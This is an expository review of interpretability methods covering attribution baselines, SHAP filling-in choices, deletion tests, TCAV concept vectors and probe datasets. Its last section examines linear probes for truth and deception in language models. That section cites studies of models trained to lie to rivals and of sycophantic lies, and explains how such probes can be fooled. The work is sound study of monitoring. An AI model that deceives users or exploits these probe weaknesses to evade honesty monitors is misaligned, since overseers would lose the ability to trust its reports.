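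Averaging attributions over baselines drawn from real cases doesn't always remove the blind spot, though. In a linear model, where each feature has a fixed weight wᵢ, the attribution with a single baseline is wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Averaging this over many baselines gives wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the feature's average across those baselines. The average baseline gives the same result, so an applicant with an average income still gets zero for income.

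In another simulation by Koenen and Wright, half of the 20 features had no effect on the outcome. Methods that averaged over many baselines separated these from the useful features more reliably than methods with a single average baseline. But averaging over many baselines takes more computation. Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients satisfied the sum rule less closely than integrated gradients did with the same number of samples. A small sample of background data also leaves a lot of random error, as it did in Merrick and Taly's bicycle-rental example.

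The auditor can also restrict the background data to a group chosen for the question, as in the earlier comparison of a rejected borrower with accepted applicants. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites a case from particle physics, where researchers look for rare events among ordinary ones. Averaging over ordinary background events gave more meaningful attributions in that case than a baseline of zero.

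A chosen comparison group is easy to misuse, because any feature that the group shares with the applicant gets an attribution of zero. A lender who compares a 62-year-old only with other 62-year-olds will correctly calculate that age contributed nothing. This comparison may be reasonable for explaining why the applicant did worse than others of the same age, but it is useless as evidence that the model ignores age. The auditor should check who is in the comparison group before reading the scores.

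Martino and Tschiatschek try to avoid choosing a baseline input by starting from a reference prediction that gives every class the same probability, which they take to represent no evidence. Their method changes the actual input in small steps until the model's prediction comes close to this reference, and it adds up the model's sensitivity along the way. The input at the end of the path serves as the baseline. For a loan model with two outcomes, the method would compare the applicant with a borderline version of the same applicant.

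This removes the need to decide what an "empty" photograph looks like, but someone still has to choose the reference prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek say that other references, such as one that favors a particular alternative class, may suit other purposes. If the path stops short of the intended prediction, the attributions explain the difference from the prediction at the point where it stopped.

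### Two ways to fill in absent features

An analyst who uses background data must also decide whether the software fills in absent features independently of the remaining features or consistently with them. This decision changed the scores in Merrick and Taly's hiring model.

Suppose a model outputs its first feature, f = x₁, and the second feature, x₂, always equals x₁ in the data. Both features average 0, and both are 1 in the case being explained. The expected output is 0 when both features are absent and 1 when both are present. It is also 1 when only x₁ is present, because the model uses only x₁.

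The two ways of filling in missing features give different results when only x₂ is present. If the software fills in x₁ independently, it draws values from the whole dataset, and the average output is 0. Adding x₂ never changes the average output, so the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If the software fills in x₁ in line with x₂, it uses only cases where x₂ is 1. In these cases x₁ is also 1, so the output is 1. Whichever feature is added first now gets the full credit, so the Shapley values are 0.5 each.

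Researchers disagree about which way is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent filling-in for almost all purposes, because the other way confuses association with causation. The model in the example would give the same output whatever x₂ was, so 0.5 is a strange score for x₂ if the scores are meant to show what the model uses. A programmer who removed x₂ because of its high score would find the output unchanged.

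Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite view for risk management. Filling in features independently creates cases that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1, and the explanation then depends on how the model handles them. A second model, f = 11x₁ − 10x₂, gives the same output as the first on every real case, because the two features are always equal. With independent filling-in, its Shapley values are 11 and −10. A reader would conclude that the features have large opposing effects, though no real case has ever shown this. Filling in the features consistently with each other gives Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 for both models.

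Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". For the loan auditor, the choice depends on what "relies on age" means. Suppose the model doesn't use age but does use the length of the applicant's credit history, which closely tracks age for most people. Independent filling-in gives age a score of zero, which is correct if the auditor is asking whether the model uses the age field. Filling in the history to match the age gives age a substantial score, which correctly shows that the model's outputs vary with age. A regulator worried about indirect discrimination would want to know the second result, but shouldn't take it as proof that the lender put age into the model.

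Filling in absent features with values consistent with the present ones is also harder. The software has to estimate which values the absent features are likely to take for every combination of present ones, and few datasets contain enough cases that match on ten features at once. The estimates come from another model, which can be wrong. This is partly why software often fills in features independently. The general-purpose version of SHAP does so by default, while the version for decision trees offers two options that give different attributions when features correlate. Sarpong and Commey want anyone who publishes Shapley values to state which kind they calculated.

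### Why a deletion test cannot pick the baseline

With so many baselines available, a test that picks the best one would help, but judging the explanations by eye doesn't work. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top left corner revealed the digit. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. Yet a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, outlined the digits and looked like the better explanation.

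Researchers therefore often use the deletion test described earlier, removing features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. The faster the output falls, the better the explanation. But removing a feature means replacing it with something, so the test needs a baseline of its own.

The linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 8 for the input (1, 5). One explanation ranks x₂ first and another ranks x₁ first. A test changes the features in ranked order and gives a better score when the output falls faster. If the test sets features to zero, starting with x₂ gives outputs of 3 and then 0, while starting with x₁ gives 5 and then 0, so the explanation that ranks x₂ first scores better. If the test instead lowers each feature by 0.5, starting with x₂ gives 7.5 and then 6, while starting with x₁ gives 6.5 and then 6, so the explanation that ranks x₁ first scores better.

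Picard and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, the best ranking orders them by weight times value, as integrated gradients does with a baseline of zero. If the test adds random noise to the features, the best ranking depends only on the weights, and a method based on plain sensitivity produces it. Their printed proof contains a sign error. The noise they add lies between 0 and 1, which raises each value, but putting the largest weight first is best only if the noise lowers the values, as in the example above. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that the best ranking under noise doesn't depend on the features' values.

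The same reasoning shows why we can't use the test to choose between baselines. For a linear model, if the test fills in the values x″, the ranking by wᵢ(xᵢ − x″ᵢ) gets the best possible score. Integrated gradients produces this ranking when its baseline is x″. An explanation can therefore get the best possible score just by using the same baseline as the test.

Real networks are not linear, but Sturmfels and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in them. They tested several baselines on 1,000 photographs, replacing the highest-ranked pixels with either an average value or a blurred version. The blurred baseline did especially well when the test also used blurring. They wondered whether a noise baseline would do better in a test that used noise, but did not run that test.

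Deletion tests also have the weakness mentioned earlier, that the output may fall only because the altered input is unusual. One remedy for images is to delete the pixels the explanation ranks highest from the training images, train a new model on them, and measure how much accuracy it loses. This takes a lot of computation, and it can fail when features carry the same information. If a model uses only the first of two nearly identical features, a correct explanation ranks that feature first. But when that feature is deleted, the retrained model can use the second one and lose almost no accuracy, so the correct explanation gets a poor score.

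Picard and colleagues examined how much the test's baseline matters. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to ResNet50, a common image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs. The baselines included solid colors, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the baseline, so a researcher could favor a method by choosing a baseline that suits it.

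Some researchers use an insertion test instead, which starts from an image made entirely of the baseline and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings were more stable. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images very different from the training data, so the stability may reflect how the network handles such images more than it reflects the explanations. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score did not help, because the rankings still depended on the baseline.

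They argue that a good baseline for such tests has to remove information and also keep the image realistic. They measured information removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and realism by comparing the network's internal activations for the altered image with those for its nearest neighbor in the training data. None of the existing baselines did well on both, and the ones that removed more information produced less realistic images.

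Filling the gaps with an image generator doesn't solve the problem. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A deletion test removes the snow first, and the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the snowy scene. The image stays realistic, but it still contains the information the classifier relies on.

To remedy this, they compute a separate baseline for each network by searching for an image that makes all the activations just before the last layer equal to zero, so that the last layer receives no information about the image. They also constrain the image to have the same mix of coarse and fine patterns as an average photograph. The resulting images differ greatly between networks. This baseline gave a better trade-off between the two requirements than the existing ones. However, the search may not find the best image,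 and a better trade-off doesn't prove that the resulting rankings are correct.

### How much scores change on ImageNet

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the explanation's own baseline. The paper proposes an alternative to integrated gradients that follows a different path, adding the coarse structure of an image before the fine detail. It compares this method with ordinary integrated gradients and with a guided version, whose path favors pixels to which the network is less sensitive. The test used 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and one classifier, ResNet18. The score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

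| Method | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Ordinary integrated gradients scores almost twice as well with a blurred baseline as with a zero baseline. The ranking of the methods also changes with the baseline. Guided integrated gradients is best with the mean baseline but scores lower than the ordinary version with the blurred baseline.

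Kim and colleagues present the table as evidence that their method is less sensitive to the baseline, and the numbers support this. But the table also shows that much of their method's advantage depends on the baseline. Their method leads ordinary integrated gradients by 0.189 with a zero baseline and by only 0.010 with a blurred one. Their main comparisons give both methods a zero baseline, which is standard practice but is also the setting in which integrated gradients does worst. The table doesn't prove that blurring gives the most faithful explanations, since the score is the same difference that Picard and colleagues found to depend on the test's baseline.

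The effect also varies between networks. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tried twelve baselines on two image classifiers, EVA-02 and ResNet101, and measured, among other things, how well the highlighted area overlapped the object in the photograph. Gaussian noise reduced the overlap on EVA-02 by three quarters, from 0.132 to 0.032, but barely changed it on ResNet101 (0.162 to 0.158). Uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31% on EVA-02 but gave the best overlap of all twelve baselines on ResNet101.

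Solid-color baselines gave overlaps within about 8% of one another on both networks. This may not hold for ordinary integrated gradients, because Myana and colleagues tested only their own variant. Their variant divides each change in the output among the pixels according to the network's sensitivity and does not multiply by the distance from the baseline, so a black pixel can get credit even against a black baseline. Overlap with the object also measures plausibility, not faithfulness, since a faithful explanation of the husky classifier would highlight the snow. Still, the opposite results on the two networks mean that an auditor can't assume a baseline that worked on one model will work on another.

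## Choosing the concepts and the examples that define them

An attribution map for a photograph shows which pixels mattered, but not whether they mattered because of their stripes, color or shape. Researchers use concepts to identify which of these properties mattered. They first have to name the concepts and supply examples of each, and different examples of the same concept can change what is measured.

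### Fitting and scoring a concept vector

The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018). For example, to test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras, a researcher picks a layer of the network and trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for striped images from those for random images. The concept vector is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points toward the activations for striped images.

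A quicker way is to subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the striped images. If a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for striped images and (1, 1) for random ones, the concept vector v would be (2, 0).

To score the zebra class, write h(x) for the layer's activations on image x, and g for the rest of the network, which turns activations into an output for "zebra". The slope for one image is

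S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇g lists how fast the output for "zebra" rises with each activation. If the gradient is (0.5, −2), the slope along the vector (2, 0) is 0.5 × 2 + (−2) × 0 = 1. A positive slope means that moving the activations slightly along the vector raises the output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images with a positive slope. A score near 1 suggests that stripes raise the output for "zebra", a score near 0 suggests that they lower it, and a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. Researchers usually repeat the procedure with new random images, average the scores, and test whether the result differs from chance.

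The TCAV score doesn't depend on the size of the slopes. Suppose eight of ten images have a slope of +0.01 and the other two have a slope of −0.5. The score is 0.8, which looks like strong support for the concept, but the mean slope is −0.092. If every slope dropped by 0.02, all ten would be negative and the score would fall to 0. An auditor would catch both problems by reporting the mean slope next to the score.

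A concept can also have a high TCAV score but rarely change a decision. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that labels photographs of celebrities as attractive or not. For women without arched eyebrows whom the classifier had labelled unattractive, the TCAV score of arched eyebrows was 0.995. They then used an image generator to add arched eyebrows to photographs of the young women in this group, which changed only 3.4% of the labels to "attractive". Removing arched eyebrows from photographs of young women who had them changed 8.5% of the labels, although the TCAV score for removal was 0.011.

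Part of this gap arises because the two methods measure different things: a small change can move an image toward the threshold without taking it across. Bjøru and colleagues also suspect that the concept vector captured other attributes that often accompany arched eyebrows in the photographs, whereas the generator changed only the eyebrows. The generated images were of modest quality, which may have affected the percentages.

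### One scene classifier and two probe datasets

Concepts can also label single neurons. Network dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compares the part of each image where a neuron is most active with the parts that people have labelled "horse", "chair" and so on. The score for a concept is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. The method labels the neuron with the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

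Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much such explanations depend on the probe dataset. They took one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and explained it twice. One explanation used ADE20k, a collection of 19,733 labelled images, and the other used Pascal, with 10,103. They did this with TCAV's concept vectors, with network dissection, and with a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the concepts people have labelled in each image. The linear model gave these concepts the most weight:

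| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

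Each list describes how the same classifier behaves on a different collection of photographs. Most people would prefer the ADE20k explanation of the hockey arena, but being more plausible does not make it more faithful. If a collection contains hardly any hockey arenas, the linear model depends on whatever appears in the few images that the classifier mistakes for one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that network dissection gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons they examined, depending on whether it used ADE20k or Pascal. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron's score for the label from the other dataset was usually below the 0.04 cutoff, which suggests that most of these neurons were not responding to both concepts.

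For TCAV, they fitted a vector for each of 32 concepts on ADE20k and another on Pascal, then measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each concept, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.078 in their text and 0.087 in their table. The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would also have a similarity near zero. Yet the vectors separated their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

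Two vectors can detect the same concept and still point in unrelated directions. Suppose that dogs raise two of a layer's activations. In one dataset, the second activation also varies for many other reasons, so the linear classifier relies on the first and produces the vector (1, 0). In another dataset, the first activation is the one that varies for other reasons, and the classifier produces (0, 1). Each vector detects dogs in its own dataset, but their cosine similarity is 0. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a vector is the model's only direction for a concept.

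Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the datasets' different contents. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% (about 100) of ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data and would not apply an explanation to images of a different kind. They admit that few large datasets have concept labels, so researchers often have little choice. The same shortage limited their own tests to one model per method.

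Language models raise the same difficulty. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google, by looking for patterns in the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly. A neuron could appear to stand for a single simple idea in one collection of texts, but its top sentences in another collection showed a different pattern. The same was true of directions that combine several neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection, and they advise researchers to test a label on several collections. Labels for latents rest on the same kind of evidence, so they can fail in the same way.

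### What more random examples can fix

Two concept vectors may also differ because they were computed with different random examples. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, by Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), isolates this effect by keeping the concept examples fixed and drawing new random examples many times. It proves that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments with images, tables, text and image-text models agreed with this result.

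The TCAV score often did not settle down in the same way. In most of their settings its variance stayed roughly constant as N grew. Wenkmann and Garreau blame images whose slope is close to zero, where the smallest change in the vector can flip the sign. Suppose that an image's true slope is μ and that the estimate has a standard deviation of σ/√N. The chance of a positive estimate is

Φ(√N μ/σ)

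where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ is zero, this is one half however large N is. If μ/σ is 0.01, the chance is 54% with 100 random examples and 84% with 10,000, so the sign does settle, but very slowly.

They recommend fitting many vectors, each from a modest number of random examples, and averaging the scores. The variance then falls in proportion to the number of vectors. For people who need the vector itself, for instance to steer a model, they recommend calculating a single vector by subtracting averages, using as many random examples as possible.

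Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the first piece of advice. Splitting a fixed number of examples among several vectors makes each vector noisier, which pulls the expected score toward 0.5. If one vector fitted to all the examples would give an image a 98% chance of a positive slope, each of four vectors fitted to a quarter of the examples would give it only an 84% chance. Schnoor and colleagues propose fitting one vector and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each image contributes Φ(S/τ), where S is its slope and τ is the standard deviation of that slope across random samples. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true slope is positive.

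In the example with ten images, suppose τ is 0.02 for each image. An image with a slope of +0.01 then contributes 0.69 instead of 1, and the score is 0.55 instead of 0.8. When every slope drops by 0.02, the score falls to 0.25 instead of 0. The new score changes much less, but it can still be above one half when the mean slope is clearly negative. It measures how sure we can be of each slope's sign, so a slope of −0.5 counts hardly more than one of −0.05.

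Schnoor and colleagues tested their score on photographs of birds, with 40 to 400 examples per vector. The smoothed scores varied less than ordinary TCAV scores, while the ranking of the concepts hardly changed. In this test, the variance of all the scores did fall as the number of examples grew, though generally more slowly than the variance of the vector. The instability that Wenkmann and Garreau describe may therefore depend on how many images have slopes near zero.

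The bird experiment also revealed an error that adding examples cannot remove. A plumage attribute may be common in some species and rare in others, so a vector fitted to all the photographs can partly encode the species. For comparison, Schnoor and colleagues built a balanced reference vector by contrasting birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results. The two vectors could give considerably different shares of positive slopes. For some of the smoothed scores, the error measured against the balanced vector rose slightly as they added examples, because the estimates were converging on the vector fitted to all the photographs.

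The same reasoning applies to ADE20k and Pascal. More random examples would bring each dataset's vector closer to its own limit, but the two limits can still differ. If our loan auditor illustrates "financially stable" with applicants who are mostly older homeowners, adding a thousand more such applicants will only make the vector reflect age more consistently. Comparing stable and unstable applicants of the same age would help. Probes for truth or deception have the same weakness.

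### Which examples count as "without the concept"

The examples that lack the concept influence the vector as much as those that have it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognize melanoma, a skin cancer, and fitted vectors for signs that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. The vectors were 50% to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random skin images, and 60% to 75% accurate when they were images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign altogether.

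But the better vectors seemed to have the wrong meaning. The vector for regular vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other, although the two signs are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues think this happened because both vectors used the same negative examples. Subtracting the average image without vessels from the average image with either regular or irregular vessels leaves a difference that includes the presence of visible vessels. Isolating regularity would require comparing regular vessels with irregular ones.

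The TCAV scores did not show this. They were similar with either kind of negative example and agreed across most layers, and irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. An auditor who looked only at these scores would have reported that the network uses medical concepts as a doctor does. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for those concepts.

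Concepts that occur together cause a related problem. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect striped triangles in generated images of simple shapes, where only triangles could be red. "Red" got a high TCAV score, although color was irrelevant to the task and the network found every striped triangle in the test set, whatever its color. The researchers call the score misleading. TCAV counts any positive slope, however small, so the network may still have treated red as weak evidence for a triangle. Either way, the score doesn't show how important red was. The researchers advise checking the similarity between concept vectors before interpreting any scores.

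They also recommend fitting vectors at several layers. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the photograph seemed to favor a malignant diagnosis at one layer and count against it at another, though the two vectors were almost equally accurate. An auditor who looked at only one of these layers would have reported a definite answer and missed the contradiction.

### Concepts that are hard to learn

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts used to explain a class are often harder to learn than the class itself. If a model recognizes a bathroom by first recognizing a toilet, toilets ought to be easier to learn than bathrooms. The researchers scored concepts and scene classes by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the true examples above the others, and adjusted it so that rare and common categories were comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the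 collection that includes ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a dataset of birds, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that explained it ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is a sensible precaution, but the evidence against the harder concepts is not conclusive. The scene scores come from a network trained for that task, while the concept scores come from a linear classifier on top of a network trained for a different task. Switching to a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, but the concepts still had far fewer labelled examples. A class can also be easier to learn than any of its parts. A model that detects toilets, showers and bathtubs unreliably may still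 detect bathrooms well, because any one of the three is enough to identify one.

### How many concepts people can use

Network dissection draws on 1,197 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to find out how many concepts a reader can handle. Participants saw a photograph, marked which of the listed concepts it contained, and guessed which of four classes the model had chosen. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

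| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts in the image that people noticed | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

As the list of concepts grew, people took longer and noticed a smaller share of them, but their predictions hardly changed. They predicted only slightly better with concepts than with example images, even though the researchers had used only photographs for which the concept explanation gave the right answer.

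Ramaswamy and colleagues propose a limit of 32 concepts, based mainly on a separate question about preferences. The prediction results alone would support a limit of eight. After seeing how accurate explanations of different lengths were, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The participants had little experience with machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

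### When the relevant concept is missing

A short vocabulary is more likely to omit the concept the model relies on. The explanation may then attribute that concept's influence to another concept. In the earlier husky example, suppose the classifier outputs 1 whenever a photograph contains snow and 0 otherwise, and the probe dataset has labels for sleds but not for snow. If 90% of the photographs with a sled and 10% of the others contain snow, a linear model will give "sled" a weight of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the explanation will not show that the classifier relies on snow.

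Bjøru and colleagues describe the same risk for their image generator. If "young" is in the vocabulary and "gray hair" is not, the generator may turn hair gray whenever it makes a face older, and the effect of hair color will be counted as an effect of age. They included gray hair in the vocabulary for a classifier that predicts whether people look young. Changing only the hair to gray made the classifier relabel 31.8% of the people it had labeled young, and 58.0% of the men in that group. Some of the gray-haired images were poor, which may have inflated these figures, but without the concept an auditor would have had no reason to investigate hair color.

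They argue against choosing concepts according to what the model ought to use, because the resulting explanation could hide unwanted behavior. For example, an auditor who expects a lender to be fair might list "income", "debt" and "payment history", and the explanation would include only those concepts.

### Listing every sufficient set of concepts

One approach is to test large vocabularies and list every combination of concepts that could account for a prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) calls a set of concepts sufficient if erasing every other concept in the vocabulary from the activations leaves the prediction unchanged. It lists the minimal sufficient sets, which contain no smaller sufficient set, and the minimal sets whose erasure changes the prediction.

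Suppose a classifier answers "ship" if it detects a harbor, or if it detects both a boat and the sea. In a photograph that contains all three, the minimal sufficient sets are {harbor} and {boat, sea}. Changing the prediction requires erasing {harbor, boat} or {harbor, sea}. Erasing one concept at a time would leave the prediction the same and wrongly suggest that none of the three mattered. Listing all of these sets also makes it harder for an auditor to report only "boat and sea" and overlook the harbor.

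The method gets its concept vectors from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same space, so adding a concept takes a few captions and no labelled images. This lets Canizales and colleagues use vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. But a list of 150 has about 10⁴⁵ possible subsets, so the search is complete only in principle. One version stops at sets of two concepts and another after 250 steps. To save time, they assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the model's output from its original prediction to a different one. If that assumption fails, a set that passes their test may not be sufficient once other concepts are restored.

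Even the limited search often found hundreds of sets per image. Most sets applied to only a few images, and in most of the cases studied, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every image. The most common sets were largely the same in two separate halves of the images.

Some of the common sets were strange, such as {fairy} and {coal} for satellite photographs of farmland. These photographs contain no fairies, so the vector named "fairy" must be responding to something else, perhaps something the vocabulary has no word for. Canizales and colleagues instead treat irrelevant concepts as a sign that the model relies on chance associations.

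A long vocabulary doesn't remove the problem of missing concepts either. Some ways of erasing concepts leave everything unnamed in place, so a "sufficient" set may preserve the prediction only with help from information outside the vocabulary. A stricter procedure first rebuilds the activations from the named concepts alone. When Canizales and colleagues tried this on two VGG19 networks, the prediction often changed before they had erased anything, and they dropped the procedure for those networks. The rebuilding step may have been too crude, or the vocabulary may have lacked something the networks use. An auditor can run the same check on any list of concepts. If rebuilding changes the prediction, the auditor can't assume that the list covers what the model relies on.

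## Choosing the texts that train a probe for truth or deception

A probe for truth or deception depends on its training texts as much as a concept vector depends on its examples. Besides being true or false, texts differ in whether they follow an instruction, how likely they are, and how they are worded. If one of these properties coincides with truth in the training texts, the probe may detect that property instead.

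### Building a truth probe

To build a linear probe for truth, a researcher collects true and false versions of simple statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". The researcher then fits a linear classifier to the model's activations h at one layer, as with a concept vector. Fitting sets the weights w and the constant k, so that the score w·h + k should be positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones.

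To train a deception probe, researchers often keep the statement the same and change the instruction before it. The model gets each fact twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, leave out the last five tokens of each fact, so the recording usually stops before the words that make the statement true or false. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions.

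The researcher then tests the probe on statements it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the probe didn't just memorize the training statements, but it doesn't show which property the probe detects. The new statements come from the same source, so if another property happens to match the labels in the training statements, it will match them in the new ones too.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the probes might be detecting something that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

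A quick way to check whether a probe relies on wording is to train a second classifier on the words alone, without the model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for Marks and Tegmark's probes. When the training statements were about cities and the test statements were negated Spanish translations, the word classifier scored 50%, which is chance, while the probes for two models scored 96% and 99%, so those probes clearly used more than wording. But when the training statements had the form "x is larger than y" and the test statements the form "x is smaller than y", the word classifier scored 0%, and the probes scored 7% and 55%. The word classifier probably scored 0% because a high number in first place tends to make the first kind of statement true and the second kind false. The probe that scored 7% may have learned something similar.

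### When two properties coincide

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 100 statements, half of them true. The instructions always asked for a true statement, so "true" coincides with "what the instructions asked for" in all 100. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 if the statement complies with the instructions and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe's score is

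s = a·t + b·c

In the training statements, c equals t, so s = (a + b)t. Every probe with a + b above zero classifies all 100 statements correctly and will do equally well on new statements of the same kind. This includes a probe that depends only on truth (a = 1, b = 0) and one that depends only on compliance (a = 0, b = 1).

To separate truth from compliance, the researcher now asks the model for false statements. A true statement then breaks the instructions, so c = −t and s = (a − b)t. A probe that detects only truth still scores 100%, but one that detects only compliance scores 0%. A probe that detects a mixture gets everything right if a > b and everything wrong if a < b.

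If the training texts include both kinds of instruction, only a probe with a > |b| classifies them all correctly. This excludes the compliance probe, but b can still be nonzero, and the probe can still track other properties that coincide with truth in these texts.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) creates this situation with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true answer is always the one the game prescribes. Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it gave every rival a false answer, then fitted a truth probe on the conversations with allies. On the conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC at the final layer was 0.006.

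A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the score of 0.006 for truth doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the truth, so any probe's AUROCs for the two properties must add up to 1, and a score of 0.006 for truth is also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of crossing the properties. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading information copied from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out.

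The coincidence can lead to this error but does not always. Two other models in the study gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and for those models the probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. With Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that came from differently worded prompts. Both were 100% accurate on the same new conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986, so no one could have used the ally results to tell which probe to trust.

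### Transfer between kinds of truth

If probes trained on one kind of truth fail on another, the model may have no single direction for truth. According to *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found in 2025 that probes transferred between similar tasks but failed across different ones, and they inferred that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

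In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. They also tested two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model drops its own answer to a science question and agrees with a user who claims to be an expert. In lies under inverted expectations, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user therefore expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

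Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. The probe trained on lies under inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each as the best single-domain probe.

The score of 0.28 makes more sense given that the "lies" in that probe's training data are true statements. If the probe had learned only to recognize true statements, it would label them as lies and score close to 0 on ordinary facts. If it had learned only to recognize statements that go against the request, it should have transferred well, since a false statement goes against a request for a fact. The score suggests that the probe learned a mixture of the two, with more of the first.

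Ying and colleagues conclude that general and narrow truth directions coexist. The first general direction they isolated was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked well in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere. A probe's failure to transfer to another domain is weak evidence against a common direction, since a probe trained on one domain need not pick it up.

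The success of the combined probe doesn't prove that the model has one internal notion of truth. Literal truth alone can't explain it, because the labels for inverted expectations are the opposite of literal truth. But the probe may be adding up several narrow directions, a possibility that Ying and colleagues raise. When they pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along the general direction, its preference for correct answers fell slightly, while most of the narrow directions raised it slightly. However, the test used only factual questions, which favors directions that came from factual statements.

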